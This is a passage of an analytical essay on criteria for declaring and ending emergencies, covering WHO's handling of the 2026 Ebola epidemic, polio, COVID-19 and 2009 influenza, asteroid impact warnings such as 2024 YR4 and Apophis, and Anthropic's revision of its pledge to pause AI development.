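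The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Its agreement is weaker confirmation than it would have been two days earlier, because members who disagreed would have had to contradict a public decision. The shortcut also sped up only the declaration. The statement of 17 May contained informal advice, and WHO issued the formal temporary recommendations on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). By then WHO had raised its rating of the risk in the Congo from high to very high. WHO's *Ebola outbreak in Africa* (2026) records that Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, had declared its own continental emergency on 18 May.

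| Date | Cases in the Congo | Deaths in the Congo | WHO's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | 8 confirmed, 246 suspected | 80 suspected | PHEIC declared |
| 20 May | 51 confirmed, almost 600 suspected | 139 suspected | PHEIC confirmed after the committee's meeting on 19 May |
| 26 August | 5,794 confirmed | 2,786 | PHEIC continued after the meeting on 18 August |
| 24 November | More than 12,000 reported | More than 5,900 | PHEIC continued after the meeting on 17 November |

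By late August the virus had spread to 60 health zones in six Congolese provinces. WHO (2026) counted only 20 cases in Uganda and one in France, and both countries had completed 42 days of monitoring without finding further spread. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records that the committee again advised in August that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, and that Tedros agreed. The new recommendations in the same document include more detailed advice for the Congo on finding and treating patients, and an added section on gatherings and movement within the country.

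At the time of the November meeting, the Congo was recording 400 to 500 new infections a week. The epidemic had grown about twice as fast in its first six months as the West African one of 2014–16, according to Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*. It was already the second largest Ebola epidemic on record. Tedros kept the PHEIC in place on the committee's advice. The updated recommendations called for better security and faster research (WHO, 2026). WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health services in the Congo since May.

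The early declaration did not stop the epidemic. It may still have helped, since neighbouring countries had time to prepare and Uganda contained the cases that reached it. But Uganda had also contained Ebola in 2019, before WHO declared an emergency over that outbreak. Nobody can say how the 2026 epidemic would have developed if WHO had waited. Fighting and shortages in the Congo, and the lack of a proven vaccine, would have been serious obstacles either way.

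Watching for further spread also produced many false alarms. Between 18 May and 28 August, WHO examined 76 signals of possible Ebola in 23 countries and territories. It ruled out 70 of them, a false alarm ratio of 92%. That ratio is acceptable when a check takes a few telephone calls and a laboratory test.

### Whether committees apply the criteria consistently

The main study of committee reasoning is *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations* (Mullen and colleagues, 2020). It covers 66 committee statements about nine events, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to COVID-19. For each statement, Mullen and colleagues recorded which criteria from the definition of an emergency the committee cited and how it explained its conclusion. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and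 inconsistently, and often failed to explain which ones an event had met. They recommended standard guidance on what each criterion means.

WHO has called very different situations "extraordinary". In 2014 it declared a PHEIC over polio, an old disease that was close to eradication, because it had begun to spread across borders again. In 2016 it declared one over clusters of birth defects and nerve disorders in places with Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that is usually mild. David Heymann, who chaired the Zika committee, and his colleagues explained in *The Lancet* that the Ebola emergency of 2014 was declared because of what scientists knew about the virus, and the Zika emergency because of what they did not know. Both are sensible reasons for alarm, but if either danger or ignorance can make an event extraordinary, a committee that wants to find one of them in a serious outbreak usually can.

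Public descriptions of the criteria also differ from the definition. In June 2019, Global Times quoted WHO as requiring an event to be "serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected" and perhaps to need "immediate" international action. These words come from WHO's public explanation of the definition, but the definition itself contains neither "sudden" nor "immediate". Both words make it harder for a long outbreak to qualify, such as an Ebola epidemic in its eleventh month, however dangerous it has become.

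Later work reached similar conclusions. In *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2021), Mark Eccleston-Turner and Clare Wenham compare past declarations with the Regulations and argue that politics influences decisions that are supposed to follow legal criteria. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19 at the request of WHO's member states, called in 2021 for "clear, objective and published criteria".

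These studies are good evidence that committees explain their judgements poorly, but weaker evidence that the judgements are inconsistent, because the outbreaks differed in many ways and the published statements are short. A better test would be to give the same case files to several independent panels and compare their answers, as Haustein and colleagues did with national officials.

### Pressure from governments and fear of travel bans

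A government can influence the decision about an outbreak on its territory in several ways. It supplies much of the evidence, has a right to be consulted, can nominate a member of the committee and can present its case to the committee. The Director-General also depends on governments for election, money and access to outbreaks.

The clearest documentary evidence of such pressure comes from West Africa, in internal WHO documents from 2014 that the Associated Press published in 2015. Officials had worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies, and a memo to Chan in June 2014 warned that it could be seen as "a hostile act". These concerns have no bearing on whether an event meets the definition. The documents don't prove that they caused the delay, because some officials also believed they could control the outbreak without a declaration.

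Fear of travel bans has a firmer basis. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) found that 58 countries went further than WHO had advised, most by barring foreigners who had recently been in the affected region. The United States banned entry by citizens of the Congo and Uganda in May 2026, although WHO had told all countries to keep their borders open. Tedros later called broad travel restrictions "an unnecessary overreaction that do more harm than good", according to Orlando Advocate's *Ebola treatment capacity expands in DR Congo as WHO issues new guidelines*. The committee used milder language in its recommendations than the statement of 17 May did. It did not recommend flight suspensions or entry bans "at the time", and it advised other countries to discourage travel to affected areas.

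Whether declarations cause the bans is less clear. In November 2021, many governments banned travellers from southern Africa within days of scientists there reporting the Omicron variant of COVID-19, although WHO had made no new declaration. Governments may react to frightening news whether or not WHO declares an emergency. If so, a committee that withholds a declaration gives up the benefits of declaring without preventing the bans, and the bans mainly deter governments from reporting outbreaks in the first place.

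The Regulations are also unclear about which way this concern should count. Under Annex 2, a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions is a reason to notify WHO. Article 12 requires the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic but does not specify whether a high risk favours a declaration. The 2019 committee, worried about doing more harm than good, treated likely restrictions as a reason against one. The cost-loss rule would count such losses too, but the published criteria don't make clear where they should be considered, so a committee may let them influence its answer to a different question, such as whether the outbreak is extraordinary.

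### Vagueness and speed

Critics argue that criteria this vague can't bind anyone. Their best evidence is the two Ebola emergencies in the eastern Congo. The same definition allowed three refusals to declare an emergency in the 2018 outbreak and a declaration within days of confirmation in the other. The facts also differed, since health workers had an effective vaccine in 2018. But someone who had read only the definition could not have predicted the date of either declaration.

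Defenders of discretion usually reply that it permits speed, and a comparison of the 2018 and 2026 outbreaks supports them. When a committee considered the outbreak in the western Congo on 18 May 2018, there were 14 confirmed cases. It advised against a declaration, and the outbreak ended with 54 confirmed and probable cases. In May 2026 there were only ten confirmed cases in two countries, but the outbreak became one of the worst in history. A threshold based on confirmed cases would have ranked the smaller outbreak as more serious, whereas experts could consider the lack of a vaccine and the signs of undetected spread. However, a count that included suspected cases would have ranked the two correctly, so the comparison is an argument against a badly chosen threshold, not against all numerical thresholds. The World Bank's pandemic insurance, which required 20 deaths in a second country,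 would have done even worse, because only two of the 2,788 deaths recorded by late August 2026 had occurred outside the Congo.

But discretion permits delay just as easily. Only the latest of the five declarations in the table came before the outbreak had a thousand recorded cases. Critics have widely attacked only one of WHO's nine declarations, over influenza in 2009, as a false alarm. A body that followed the cost-loss rule with a threshold of a few per cent would expect many more. Nine declarations are too few to calculate WHO's actual threshold, and some responded to harm that was already widespread. Still, the pattern suggests that WHO has usually required strong evidence, which would make sense only if its members believed that a declaration was very costly or achieved little.

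The Independent Panel thought that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency a week earlier, at the committee's first meeting. It was more critical of the many governments that did little in February 2020, the month after the declaration, while they waited to see how the disease would spread. Clearer criteria would not fix the whole problem, because a faster declaration is less useful if governments ignore it.

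Some changes would make the criteria more binding without delaying decisions. A committee could answer separately whether an event is extraordinary, whether it threatens other countries and whether it could need a coordinated response, and give its reasons for each answer. The declaration of 17 May 2026 included these answers and reasons within two days of laboratory confirmation, so lack of time doesn't justify omitting them. WHO could require the same for refusals to declare an emergency, where the lack of a clear reason has caused most of the trouble. It could also publish the number of members on each side, as Tedros did informally for mpox, and list the expected harm from travel bans as a separate factor. Readers could then tell whether a committee doubted the danger or feared the consequences of announcing it.

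Publishing reasons has two drawbacks. Members may speak less freely if their governments can work out how they argued, and reluctant governments could use a published split as an excuse to ignore a declaration. Publishing vote counts without names reduces the first problem. The second is harder to avoid, but hiding the split would also hide how uncertain the experts were, which is useful for governments to know.

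The speed of the 2026 decision also depended on the cooperation of governments, which no wording of the criteria can guarantee. The Congo and Uganda agreed with Tedros, so he could declare an emergency before the committee met. A government that objected could use up the 48 hours of consultation, send the question to the committee, and withhold data the committee needed. It could not prevent a declaration, but it could make the evidence look thin enough for a cautious committee to wait.

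## Warning while the evidence is incomplete: asteroid impacts

Astronomers publish impact warnings that they expect to withdraw. They usually have only a few days of observations of a newly found asteroid, and these fit many slightly different orbits. If the asteroid would hit Earth on some of those orbits, astronomers calculate a probability of impact, which further observations nearly always reduce to zero. In January 2025, astronomers formally warned the world's governments about such an asteroid for the first time. They withdrew the warning 26 days later.

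### The Torino scale

The Torino scale rates a possible impact from 0 to 10 by its probability and the energy it would release. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, created it. A working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 at a meeting in Turin, according to The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale*.

| Level | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | The chance is effectively zero, or the object is too small to do damage |
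| 1 | Normal | A routine discovery with an extremely unlikely impact |
| 2–4 | Meriting attention by astronomers | Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of local destruction, and level 4 at least a 1% chance of regional devastation |
| 5–7 | Threatening | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global catastrophe |
| 8–10 | Certain collision | Local, regional or global destruction |

The two highest ratings so far show that a rating depends on impact energy as well as probability. Apophis (in 2004) and 2024 YR4 (in 2025) both reached an impact probability of about 3%, but Apophis was rated level 4 and 2024 YR4 level 3. Apophis is about 375 metres across and 2024 YR4 about 60, so Apophis has roughly 240 times the volume.

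The labels in the table come from a revision announced in 2005. Astronomers replaced the original label for levels 2 to 4, "meriting concern", to avoid needlessly scaring the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming*. Level 1 changed from "meriting careful monitoring" to "normal" after exaggerated press coverage. Apophis had caused alarm a few months before the announcement but did not prompt the revision. MIT News (2005) dates the new wording to a book chapter published in autumn 2004, after nearly a year of consultation.

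The new text also specifies who should respond. At levels 3 and 4, astronomers should keep observing, and the public and officials need to pay attention only if the possible impact is less than ten years away. From level 5 upwards, governments may need contingency plans. These instructions give officials clear guidance, which the phrase "meriting concern" does not. Asteroids still make the news, however, and 2024 YR4 became the top communications issue at the European Space Agency (ESA).

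### When governments and space agencies act

The Torino scale does not require anyone to act. Two bodies founded in 2014 on the recommendation of a UN team use separate thresholds. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to plan missions that could study or deflect an asteroid. Their *Status report* (2017) sets out the thresholds.

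| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | More than 1% | More than 10 metres | No limit stated |
| Preparations begin on the ground | More than 10% | More than 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning missions | More than 1% | More than 50 metres | Within 50 years |

IAWN and SMPAG describe the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late, and as a figure people can understand. They based the size limits on likely damage. Most objects larger than 10 metres can have effects at ground level, and the 20-metre limit reflects the surprising damage from an asteroid of about 18 metres that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. The criteria also give a brightness equivalent to each size limit, for use when astronomers know only how bright an asteroid is. This avoids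 the kind of confusion that arose in Gaza over arm measurements, which the IPC's fact sheet had left out.

The cost-loss rule would set a lower probability threshold for larger asteroids, because they would do more harm. IAWN's threshold is the same for all asteroids above the minimum size, so a 1.1% chance of being hit by an 11-metre asteroid would prompt a warning, but a 0.9% chance of being hit by one a kilometre across would not. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* defends the thresholds as simple and easy to understand. The threshold determines when governments receive a direct message, but astronomers also publish possible impacts with probabilities far below 1%. ESA's public risk list contained 1,743 asteroids and comets in early February 2025, according to ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025).

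The thresholds appear unchanged since they were applied to 2024 YR4. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists the work on them as "completed and applied". In February 2026, IAWN (2026) decided that possible impacts on bodies other than Earth, such as the Moon, do not require a formal alert, although a threat to people there might justify a stronger notification. It reported no change to the thresholds for Earth impacts.

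### Why the probability rises before it falls

Suppose the asteroid's possible paths form a line 100 Earth diameters long, with every position equally likely and Earth somewhere on the line. Earth takes up one of the 100 diameters, so the chance of impact is about 1%. New observations then shorten the line to 30 diameters. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. The asteroid's path has not changed, but astronomers have ruled out many of the ways it could miss. One more observation may shorten the line to five diameters that do not include Earth, which would drop the chance to zero.

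When the line of the asteroid's possible positions shrinks from 100 Earth diameters to 30, Earth stays on it about 30% of the time. A 1% impact probability therefore has a 30% chance of rising to about 3.3% and a 70% chance of dropping to zero, so the average is still 1%. If astronomers expected the probability to rise on average, they should already have published a higher figure.

The same reasoning limits how many cases can get worse. Of 1,000 asteroids that each have a 1% chance of impact, about ten will hit. If more than 100 of them later reached 10%, more than ten would be expected to hit, which contradicts the original figure. So at most one in ten can be expected to reach 10%, the threshold for preparations on the ground.

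### 2024 YR4 from discovery to withdrawal

On 27 December 2024, an ATLAS survey telescope in Chile recorded an asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier. Astronomers announced it as 2024 YR4 within 12 hours, and impact-monitoring centres soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Probability of Earth impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2024 | Below 1% | Torino level 1 |
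| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | Torino level 3 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first warning |
| Early February | About 1.5% | Observations continue |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN waits for confirmation |
| 23 February | 0.004% | Further observations confirm the drop |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN withdraws the warning |

IAWN issued its warning only after three orbit centres agreed that the probability of impact had passed 1%, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passed the warning to all 193 member states the next day. IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. According to the notification, the probability could rise to "a couple tens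 of percent" by April but was more likely to fall back below 1%. Governments that had read this had no reason to be surprised when the probability rose to 3.1% or when the warning was withdrawn.

SMPAG's thresholds for probability and time had also been met, and its size threshold probably had too. Reaching these thresholds was supposed to start planning, but it only prompted a meeting on 31 January, where members agreed that it was too early to begin. The decision turned out well, but it shows that SMPAG treats its criteria as guidance.

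On 4 February, IAWN (2025) decided that it would notify governments again if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. Moonlight then prevented new observations from 9 to 15 February. When observations resumed, the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed larger telescopes, and the new measurements lowered the probability. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports 504 observations by 63 stations over the whole campaign.

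Astronomers also searched old images for the asteroid. If it was going to hit Earth in 2032, it must have been in a particular part of the sky in September 2016. The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona had photographed that area, and nobody could find the asteroid in the images. Its absence suggested that it would miss Earth, but it would have been barely bright enough to show up. The Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations, had already published conditions for treating such an absence as evidence, and these images did not meet them. Because the conditions were set in advance, they kept astronomers from giving the all-clear too early.

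### Warnings that new observations cannot settle

The warning could have stayed in force much longer. Astronomers expected to lose sight of 2024 YR4 from the ground in April 2025 and not see it again until June 2028, only four and a half years before the possible impact. When asked at a later meeting whether 2026 would have been too late to act, SMPAG's chair said it would have been extremely challenging, but not necessarily too late (IAWN, 2025).

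Smaller asteroids become too faint to observe sooner. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) considers a 10-metre asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. Telescopes on the ground would have lost it in early February 2025, when the probability of impact was still above 1%. Only the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) could have followed it long enough to rule out an impact. New survey telescopes will find many more small asteroids, so IAWN may have to issue warnings that it can neither confirm nor withdraw for years.

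After astronomers had ruled out an Earth impact, it remained an open question whether 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032, with the chance put at about 4%. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a lunar impact would release as much energy as 6.5 million tonnes of TNT and leave a crater about a kilometre wide. Some debris would eventually reach Earth as meteors, and researchers worried about damage to satellites.

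Readers can check the 4% using the orbit figures that de Wit and colleagues published, which give the asteroid's position in 2032 as a distance along a line from a reference point. The best estimate before the new observations was 269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it passed between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres, and a normal distribution gives about a 4% chance of that. If new observations had halved the uncertainty without moving the estimate, the chance would have risen to about 6%.

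JWST observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026. The estimate moved to 280,610 kilometres and the standard deviation shrank to 720 kilometres, which put the impact zone about 28 standard deviations away. On 5 March, IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reported that the chance of a lunar impact had dropped to zero. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. The observations also ruled out any impact with Earth in the next 100 years.

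### Apophis

Astronomers discovered Apophis in June 2004. That December, they calculated an almost 3% chance that it would hit Earth in 2029. Apophis spent four days at level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest rating any object has received. Astronomers then found it in images that the Spacewatch project had taken three months before its discovery, and the longer record of its orbit ended the alarm within days.

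Observers of 2024 YR4 found no useful old images during the alert and had to wait for new measurements. *2024 YR4* (2026) later identified a possible sighting from 2016, but by then an Earth impact had already been ruled out.

An all-clear for an asteroid needs to specify the dates it covers, because ruling out an impact on one date does not rule out impacts on others. Astronomers did not rule out an Apophis impact in 2036 until 2013, or one in 2068 until 2021, according to The Watchers (2025). Apophis will pass within 31,600 kilometres of Earth on 13 April 2029. IAWN's all-clear for 2024 YR4 did specify a period, finding no significant potential for an impact in the next century.

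### What other fields can copy

Asteroids are unusually well suited to provisional warnings. Their orbits follow known laws, so several centres can calculate the probability of an impact independently and compare results. Astronomers can also predict when better evidence will arrive, and observing an asteroid does not change its path. Waiting a few weeks for better evidence used up little of the almost eight years left before the possible impact.

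In an epidemic, harm can grow every week while experts wait, and the outcome depends on how people respond to the warning. The risks of a new technology are even harder to calculate, because there is no equivalent of the laws of motion to predict them and the company that built it may own the evidence. An organization could publish an estimate of 1.3% for either hazard, but the figure would look more precise than it was.

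Other organizations can still copy how IAWN prepared its audience. A first warning can explain which observations are coming, how far the probability might move, and what would lead to a second message. IAWN's plan for an asteroid that faded from view is especially useful elsewhere, because doubt is likely to persist in most fields. The low threshold for a warning also depends on the first response being inexpensive. For 2024 YR4, that response was mostly more telescope time. Nobody has yet tested the 10% threshold for preparations on the ground in a real case. IAWN has discussed using a scenario with an impact probability above 10% in a 2027 exercise to involve emergency services.

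An auditor can also check whether an agency's estimates tend to move in one direction after publication. If its first figures usually turn out too low, the agency is probably understating the risk to avoid alarm. Showing this takes a long record, because most honest 1% estimates fall to zero and a few rise sharply.

Openness is harder to copy, because astronomers have little choice about it. Asteroid observations are public, so outsiders can calculate the same probability and would notice if officials kept it quiet. NASA and ESA held back some figures for 2024 YR4 while they resolved differences between their calculations, then published together. A government or company that controls its own data can keep a risk secret for much longer, so its criteria would have to require early disclosure.

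## Ending an emergency and revising its criteria

The International Asteroid Warning Network told governments that it would write to them again if the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth fell below 1%. WHO has no comparable figure for ending a global health emergency. COVID-19 was an emergency for three years and three months, and polio has been one for more than 12 years.

### When an emergency is over

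The Director-General ends a PHEIC much as he declares one, by consulting the affected governments, hearing the Emergency Committee and then deciding. Affected governments can also propose an end. The 2005 Regulations contained no test for when an emergency was over until states added one in 2024. Under that test, an emergency is over when the event no longer meets the definition of a PHEIC. The decision to end an emergency therefore depends on the same undefined word, "extraordinary", as the decision to declare one.

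WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, when China had reported 170 deaths. When Tedros ended it on 5 May 2023, countries were still reporting a death about every three minutes, or roughly 3,400 a week, which is about 20 times the total reported by the day of the declaration. The committee pointed to falling deaths and hospital admissions and to widespread immunity. The disease still killed many people, but it had become familiar and health services could plan for it, so it was fair to say it was no longer "extraordinary". Still, nobody could have used that word to predict the date. In January 2023 the committee had also discussed whether the world would stop paying attention if the emergency ended. That worry is reasonable, as is the fear of travel bans, but neither has a place in the definition.

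Polio shows how long an emergency can last under the same rules. WHO declared the polio emergency on 5 May 2014 because progress toward eradication was slipping. Poliovirus had almost stopped crossing borders in 2012 and early 2013, but by the end of 2013 international spread accounted for 60% of cases, according to the committee's statement in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Polio [to 10 May 2014]* (2014). WHO (2015) counted 359 cases of paralysis in 2014. In 2026 Afghanistan and Pakistan, the last two countries where wild poliovirus is endemic, had together reported four such cases by August, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026).

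At its 45th meeting, the committee still found unanimously, and with good reason, that polio was a PHEIC. Laboratories had found the virus in 57 environmental samples in Pakistan that year, and vaccinators could not reach about 250,000 children in one part of the north-west. The committee warned against treating the fall in cases as proof that vaccination was good enough for eradication. A rule that ended the emergency at a low case count would stop the work just before it was finished. The natural end point is therefore eradication. In its *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025), WHO expected to certify eradication of the wild virus by 2027. WHO has not published eradication as the criterion for ending the emergency, but it could do so.

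### What periodic review forces

WHO's temporary recommendations last only three months at a time, so the Director-General has to keep reconsidering whether the emergency should continue, and the committee has to keep reporting its views. The declaration has no expiry date and would remain in force if nobody acted, even after the recommendations lapsed.

Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations also may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of WHO's member states) after the declaration, but this limit proved weak. For polio, that was the Assembly of May 2015. WHO told that meeting that the committee would consider whether to continue the temporary recommendations or to propose standing recommendations, which WHO can issue for a lasting risk without an emergency. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO [to 28 May 2016]* (2016) records an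 extension of the temporary recommendations from 20 May 2016, and WHO was still extending them a decade later. One could argue that each new finding of an emergency restarts the time limit, but the Regulations do not expressly provide for that. For COVID-19, by contrast, WHO issued standing recommendations in August 2023, three months after the emergency ended.

Even the three-month cycle is hard to follow from outside. The 45th meeting took place in May 2026, but WHO didn't announce the result until 25 August, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*. Daily Pakistan dates the extension to 21 August, while the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* dates it to May. TravelHealthPro's *Polio* (2026), a British travel advice page, lists a statement from a 46th meeting, published on 13 November,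 but doesn't give the meeting's outcome.

A better design would let the declaration itself lapse unless the body renewed it, with reasons for each part of the definition. The threshold for renewal can differ from the threshold for declaring. Suppose three more months of response cost $300 million, and that if the authority stands down and the danger returns, restarting late allows $30 billion of extra harm. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of a return exceeds 0.3/30, or 1%. The worked example in the section on costs set the threshold for a new declaration at 2%, so between 1% and 2% the authority should keep an existing emergency open but not declare a new one. A lower threshold for ending also keeps the authority from repeatedly declaring and ending an emergency as the evidence fluctuates around a single value.

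### The influenza pandemic of 2009

The 2009 influenza pandemic led to a dispute because WHO seemed to change its criteria during the event. A new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States that spring. WHO declared its first PHEIC on 25 April and announced phase 6, the top of its pandemic scale, on 11 June. By then, 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases and 144 deaths.

The phases measured geographical spread, not severity. Phase 5 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 required the same in at least one more country in another region. A mild virus could therefore reach the top of the scale as easily as a deadly one. Some governments had also signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so they were committed to buying before anyone knew how dangerous the disease was.

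Until early May 2009, a page on WHO's website described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase after a CNN reporter asked how it applied to the new virus. WHO said the phrase had never been part of its formal definition, and the phases it had drafted before the outbreak did not mention severity. But it made the change between the first declaration and phase 6, without a public explanation, and critics concluded that WHO had loosened its criteria so that the virus would meet them.

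The charge of bad faith grew in June 2010, when the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had received money from the drugs' manufacturers. The same month, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticized WHO's lack of openness. WHO had withheld the names of its Emergency Committee's members to protect them from outside pressure, so nobody else could check them for conflicts of interest until WHO published the names after the pandemic.

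An independent review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the review of the 1976 swine flu campaign, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It criticised WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity, making the phases needlessly complex, keeping the emergency committee's membership secret and responding poorly to questions about the definition. WHO had considered the change to its website a matter of tidying, but it made people less willing to assume that WHO had acted in good faith.

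New guidance, issued as an interim version in 2013 and finalized in 2017, replaced the numbered phases with four broad ones (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition). The new phases describe the global situation and no longer determine what each country should do. Governments assess their own risk, and WHO separately assesses severity, based on how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how heavily it burdens health services. Because governments face different consequences from acting or waiting, they should act at different probabilities of a pandemic, and this approach lets them. But it also gives up most of the value of a trigger, because a government can no longer point to a phase as its reason to act.

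### The pandemic emergency

COVID-19 prompted the opposite complaint, that WHO's alert was too weak. When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, the word had no force under the Regulations. The United States proposed a broad set of amendments in January 2022. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, by Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, reports that more than 100 states then proposed or endorsed over 300 changes, and that negotiators adopted a small fraction of them. The Assembly approved the resulting amendments on 1 June 2024.

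The amendments define a pandemic emergency as a PHEIC that meets every condition below.

| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A communicable disease causes it | A chemical or radiation emergency cannot qualify, however large |
| It has wide geographical spread to and within several states, or a high risk of it | How many states, and how much spread within each |
| It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or there is a high risk that it will | Whether weak health systems make an outbreak more likely to qualify |
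| It causes substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade, or there is a high risk that it will | Whether disruption from governments' own restrictions counts |
| It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving whole governments and societies | How to test this, since it describes the response and not the disease |

A committee can act before hospitals are overwhelmed, because a "high risk" is enough to meet the three conditions about harm. No condition includes a figure for "high", so early outbreaks remain difficult to judge. A wave of travel bans in response to an outbreak could also help it qualify, because one of the conditions is disruption. Emergency Committees have so far applied the definition to polio and to the 2026 Ebola epidemic, and concluded both times that the event did not meet it.

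Negotiators rejected an "early action alert", which would have let WHO issue recommendations for events that fell short of a PHEIC. The amendments therefore kept the all-or-nothing choice that had troubled the COVID-19 committee in January 2020.

The higher level also has few consequences of its own so far. It is supposed to activate parts of the Pandemic Agreement, under which participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. States cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and talks in November 2026 ended without a final text, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty.

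Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States, which had started the amendment process. Seven wanted parliamentary approval first. The other four appear to have had political objections, mainly that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were on a slower timetable because they had rejected an earlier change to the deadlines. The amendments therefore applied to 182 of 196 states when they took effect on 19 September 2025. Rebel News reported that Canada has since accepted them, with effect from 19 May 2026.

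That earlier change, adopted in 2022, cut the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to ten. It sped up revision but gave parliaments less time to agree, which may have increased the number of rejections. If WHO declared a pandemic emergency now, the states that still reject the amendments would not have accepted that level of alert. They would still be bound by the older rules on PHEICs, since every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC.

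### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can revise its criteria without persuading 196 governments, so outsiders have more reason to watch how it revises them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

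Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will lead development and the world may end up less safe. It also reported that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some safeguards in its earlier plans, such as protecting a model from theft by a well-resourced state, were probably impossible for any company without government help.

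Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage, so a pledge it may withdraw once competitors catch up never restrained it. Kydland and Prescott described this time-inconsistency problem using the example of a government that says it won't protect a flood plain but builds levees once people have settled there. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in TIME that danger could rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. And if every developer will pause only when it has a clear lead, none of them will pause in a close race.

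Anthropic's reasons differ in strength. The company learned by running tests that they are difficult to interpret, which justifies rewriting a threshold that depends on them. Competition is a weaker reason, because the company knew in 2023 that it had rivals. The first version allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state racing towards catastrophe. A 2024 version extended the exception to cases where a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 competition became part of the ordinary rule. Openly dropping a promise is still better than keeping it on paper and breaking it, because outsiders can see what has changed.

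### Why outcomes mislead

People usually want to revise a criterion after a bad outcome, when they are least able to judge it fairly. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of medical decisions, such as whether to operate, along with the odds the doctor knew at the time. Participants rated the same decision worse when the patient died than when the patient recovered.

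Emergency declarations pose a further difficulty because a successful response removes the evidence that it was necessary. In the 1990s many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so programmers feared that software would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax.

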